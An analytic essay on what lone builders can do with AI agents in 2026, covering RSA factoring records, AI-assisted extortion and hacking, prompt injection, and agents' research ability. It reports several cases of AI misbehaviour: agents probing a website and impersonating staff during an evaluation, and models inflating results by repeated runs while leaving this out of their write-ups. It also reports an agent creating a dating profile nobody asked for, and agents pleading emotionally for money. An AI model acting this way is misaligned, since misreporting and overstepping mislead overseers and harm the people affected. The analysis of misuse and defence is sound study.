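In September 2026, two people working with coding agents, neither of them a hobbyist, broke the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. An RSA challenge number is the product of two large primes, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can work out which two.

Eric Lu of Cognition used the company's coding agent, Devin, to factor an 862-bit RSA number on 3 September. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one with Claude sixteen days later. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, then ran it on idle machines.

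In both cases, a person set the goal and an agent did much of the programming, the same division of labour as with AutoGPT. The task suited an agent unusually well, because anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the two primes. That check would soon have exposed an imaginary success like the one AutoGPT recorded for its user survey.

The records are a poor guide to what an individual could do at home. Lu and Weis worked for AI companies, and the computation needed many expensive processors. A hobbyist could rent a similar agent and ask it to adapt the same software, but would also have to pay for the processors.

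### Rerunning the 2023 agents

The cleanest test would be to run both GPT-4 and a 2026 model in the old scaffold, AutoGPT, and in a newer one, OpenClaw. The 2026 model should do well even in AutoGPT if the model was the main problem, and GPT-4 should do well in OpenClaw if the scaffold was.

Half of that experiment is no longer possible. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* scheduled the remaining GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo models in its API, along with a version of GPT-3.5, to shut down on 23 October 2026, and GPT-4 was shut down as planned. METR (2026) had a milder form of the same problem when it updated its tests in January. It re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others would have needed substantial scaffold changes.

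The scaffolds have lasted better than the models. Mialon and colleagues recorded the exact version of AutoGPT they tested, and its code is still public. Of the four models Yang and colleagues tried, only Vicuna, which scored zero, had downloadable parameters, so it is the only one an outsider can still be sure of running.

Someone could still run the 2023 version of AutoGPT with a 2026 model. They would have to update the code that calls the API, but should probably leave the rest unchanged, including the prompt and the helper agents. A high score on GAIA's withheld questions would be strong evidence that GPT-4 had been the main obstacle, but a low score would be harder to interpret, because a prompt written around GPT-4's weaknesses might hold back a model that doesn't share them.

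## Could a lone builder with such an agent do serious harm?

A lone builder with such an agent could do serious harm, at least through computer crime. In 2025, one person used a coding agent in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. There is much less evidence that an individual could cause the kind of catastrophe ChaosGPT's maker asked for in a prompt. Running an agent also does not yet bring anyone much closer to building a dangerous general AI.

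### One willing person

In its April 2023 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety used ChaosGPT to warn that once an AI could cause severe harm, one ill-intentioned user would be enough to bring it about. It called this the unilateralist's curse.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg coined the term "unilateralist's curse" for a slightly different problem. Everyone in a group means well and any of them can act alone, so the person who most overestimates the benefits goes ahead. Someone who wants to destroy humanity has different motives, but in both cases the outcome depends on the most extreme member of the group, however sensible the rest are.

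Suppose 100,000 people can use a dangerous agent, and each independently has a one in 100,000 chance of trying to cause a disaster with it. The chance that nobody tries is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one person tries is about 63%. With a million users, an attempt is almost certain, even though nearly all the users are harmless.

An attempt can fail, of course. The last column assumes that one attempt in a hundred succeeds:

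| People with access | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1 million | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The argument therefore depends on two assumptions: that the agent can do the harm when asked, and that more than a small fraction of those who try will get past defenders. The newsletter stated the first openly, with the words "if one day", and did not discuss the second. If defenders stop 99 attempts in 100, it takes a hundred times as many users to produce the same risk. But even a 1% chance of success would be alarming if the harm were large enough.

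Each attempt is also likely to affect later ones. A well-publicised success would attract imitators, while a failure might lead defenders to fix the weakness before anyone else tried to exploit it.

ChaosGPT is poor evidence for how many people would try to do serious harm. Within a week of AutoGPT's release, somebody gave it the goal of destroying humanity, but that person was performing for an audience, and far more people will type such a goal as a joke than will work towards it.

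The number of people with access is easier to predict, because prices are falling. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. If that continues, a job that needs $10,000 of AI use today will cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two years.

### Cutting off the model

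The first argument against this worry is that the hobbyists of 2023 rented their models, so a company could stop them by closing their accounts. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) that it banned the extortionist's accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. By then, the extortionist had already targeted the 17 organisations.

A ban also works less well if the account belongs to someone else. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign that spring entirely on API keys stolen from the company's customers, who paid the bills. The company could cancel a stolen key, but it first had to notice the hacker's requests among the customer's legitimate ones.

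Providers can also make a model refuse. Anthropic examined hacking cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and found that the criminals had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but never Fable or Mythos, which have safeguards against harmful hacking. This is encouraging, but the company can only count the misuse it detects, and the criminals may have found the other models good enough.

None of these controls apply to an open-weight model running on the user's own machine. Such models are some months behind the best, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's index of cybersecurity ability. Leading closed models had scored between 157 and 165 in March and April, and the best in October scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a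 few tests.

If the gap stays the same, a company that restricts a dangerous capability only delays its spread by about half a year, though that time is useful to defenders.

A test of GLM-5.3 shows that a skilled person could already use an AI model to attack a popular browser without any company's permission. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the test, in which researchers had the model attack recent versions of Firefox, which has more than 200 million users, on computers cut off from the internet. The model built working attacks on six versions without human help, for about $1,000 each, a sum many hobbyists could afford. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome. They were also specialists who knew how to set the model up, so a beginner might well have failed.

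### Defenders and the physical world

Defenders can use the best models before open-weight ones catch up. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious software vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This meant that many more flaws than usual were on their way to being fixed.

But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 worked from fixes that had not yet reached users. A surge in fixes could make users less safe for a while, unless developers deliver them quickly.

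Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable rise in such incidents since the release of Claude Fable 5. This is decent evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on ordinary people. The polls are little help in judging the risk of rare disasters, which would not show up until one happened, or of thefts from companies whose customers never find out.

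The builders' lack of physical means is a stronger objection to the ChaosGPT scenario. An agent produces text, code and messages. To turn these into a weapon, a person would still need practical skill, materials and equipment, and buying the materials and equipment gives other people a chance to notice. A better model can help with planning, but it cannot remove all these obstacles.

However, hackers can reach some physical equipment through software. Anthropic describes a break-in at an energy company after which the intruders claimed they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. In the same report, Anthropic lists biological misuse and conventional weapons among the seven kinds of activity it disrupted, so people's attempts have not been limited to hacking.

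### Deliberate harm

The 2025 extortion campaign is the clearest case of one person using an agent to do serious damage. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find ways into networks, collect passwords and sort through stolen files. Claude also helped choose what to steal, worked out ransom amounts from the victims' finances, and wrote the threats. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists demands ranging from $75,000 to more than $500,000 but does not say whether anyone paid.

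ChaosGPT had a goal but no workable plan and no access to anything dangerous. In this case, the operator chose an achievable goal and gave the agent suitable tools, and the agent could do much of the work. Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of a criminal team. Anthropic could see the operator's requests, so it is a good source on what Claude did. But the comparison with a team is a judgement, since nobody knows what this person would have managed without Claude. The operator had given Claude written instructions on preferred techniques, so they were probably not a beginner.

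In another case from the same year, someone with much less skill sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic thought the seller could not have built or repaired its main components without Claude. The seller used the AI more to write code than to act on its own, and any damage would have depended on what the buyers did.

The hacker with the stolen keys targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in 2026. The hacker's agents took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, some including people's political opinions. Leaked political opinions can put people at risk for years, because people cannot change them as they would a password. The hacker had also built a search tool for exposing people's personal details.

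These are selected cases, and Anthropic says that the ones in its 2026 report are not typical misuse. A wider count comes from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported attacks in which somebody used AI or credibly appeared to:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

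The AI ran 25 of the 289 attacks on its own, was semi-autonomous in 67, and only assisted a person in the other 197. The shift from advice to action may partly reflect how the data were gathered, because the database counts published reports and investigators were probably looking harder for AI by 2026. Only 57 of the attacks had reports from two or more independent publishers. The database also includes attacks by governments and criminal gangs, so we can't use it to measure how much harm individuals did.

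### Harm that nobody asked for

Harmful accidents can be common even if few people intend harm. If one agent in a thousand causes such an accident each year, 100,000 agents will cause about a hundred. The damage from each is usually limited by what the owner has let the agent access, which for an OpenClaw user can include email, files and passwords.

In February 2026, a computer science student discovered that his OpenClaw agent had made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site for people represented by AI agents, and was screening possible partners. He had told the agent to explore sites made for agents but had not asked it to find him a date. He said the profile did not describe him accurately. At least one other profile on the site used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. It is unclear whether an agent or its owner chose the photographs, so their use may have been deliberate.

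An agent's owner can also be the victim of someone else's scheme. Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party "skill" for OpenClaw and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. It also used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent reads, in the hope that the model will obey them as if they came from its owner. Anthropic lists prompt injection against OpenClaw installations among the methods used by opportunistic criminals.

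One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the program was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, made installation easier, which will probably bring in more of these people. It still did not automatically run untrusted code in a sandbox, a closed-off area where the code can do little damage.

Professionals also have accidents with agents. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three events that October, involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which agents in a safety evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. The agents got no private data. If a company that works on evaluations can lose track of what its agents are doing, so can a hobbyist who leaves one running overnight.

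The begging agents of September 2026 fall somewhere between accident and intent. Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that the technology site Futurism had received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands. Many offered to write articles for money, while others offered services such as fact-checking or the chance to name any street on Earth. An agent called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. It explained that every action used up its token budget, so finding work was "a survival mechanic".

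Yun's plea resembles ChaosGPT's wish for immortality, because in both cases people had created the threat to the agent's existence. A model told that its budget is running out can easily write a sad email about it, whether or not the model feels sad. The platform's makers built a system that rewarded emotional pressure, though they may not have asked for it.

The harm in this case was a nuisance. Yun's service had received no orders in 26 days, whereas Truth Terminal had got $50,000 from one investor by asking in public. But emails cost so little to send that begging could be profitable even if only one recipient in several thousand gave in, and the idea of letting a childlike character die would upset some recipients.

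### Could an agent help its owner build a dangerous AI?

Running an agent does not change the underlying model, though an agent that was good enough at AI research could improve models for its owner.

Agents already do part of that work. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that most people its author meets at the leading laboratories now write code entirely through AI. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, which is about as high as the test can usefully measure. Research also requires new ideas, which a good programmer does not necessarily have.

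*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. Epoch compared the results with a recent method, invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about that method. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

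GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain when results were compared after similar amounts of time, apparently mostly by copying older methods. By a more generous measure, it achieved 35%, but that ignores that its method made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. The best score from ten runs of a useless method will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.

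This would be a particular problem for a lone builder. Epoch's researchers knew enough to find the false gains, but a hobbyist who needs an agent to do the research may not be able to check its work. The hobbyist could spend thousands of dollars on chips and end up with a confidently worded report about a method that does not work.

Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it had probably seen the human paper in training, and it rebuilt part of that paper's method without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 also seems to have known the paper. It tried the method and gave up after several bad results. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about whether newer models are more inventive. Neither model matched the original, which suggests that carrying out a known idea was still difficult.

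Prime Intellect ran a longer contest in which 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with eight powerful chips per run and up to eight days. The company chose the task partly because an agent gets quick feedback on each change. It was not strongly convinced that the winning methods would work for training large models.

### How soon could that change?

The heads of the AI labs expect agents to overcome these limits soon. Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was a few years away. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that an AI able to design its own successor without human help "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The company said people were then making less than 10 percent of the decisions about the direction of its work with Claude.

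These companies know more about their unreleased models than outsiders do, but they also raise money on such expectations. One of their success stories is easy to read too much into. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague request. Sol also got 15% in Epoch's test. The two results are compatible if Sol can apply established methods well but rarely invents good ones.

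Agents seem to face a similar limit in ordinary research work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, and Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met its standards. The best did well at coding and data analysis but badly at designing experiments and interpreting results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, so a builder who used one to avoid being cut off would have a noticeably worse research assistant.

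Relying on this for long would be a mistake. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and say current models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Their test also covers only one invention, and a model might do better on another.

A lone builder with an excellent automated researcher would still be short of computing power. Thousands of dollars can pay for experiments on an existing model, but not for training a frontier model from scratch. Large companies could run the same researcher on far more chips, so the builder would probably remain behind them.

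A lone builder could still do harm with AI that lags behind the companies'. If today's open-weight models match the closed ones of half a year ago, the easiest way for a lone builder to get a dangerous AI is to wait for a company to train one and release its weights. An agent that was good at the later stages of training could then help its owner strengthen the downloaded model, or remove its refusals, for a small fraction of what the company spent.
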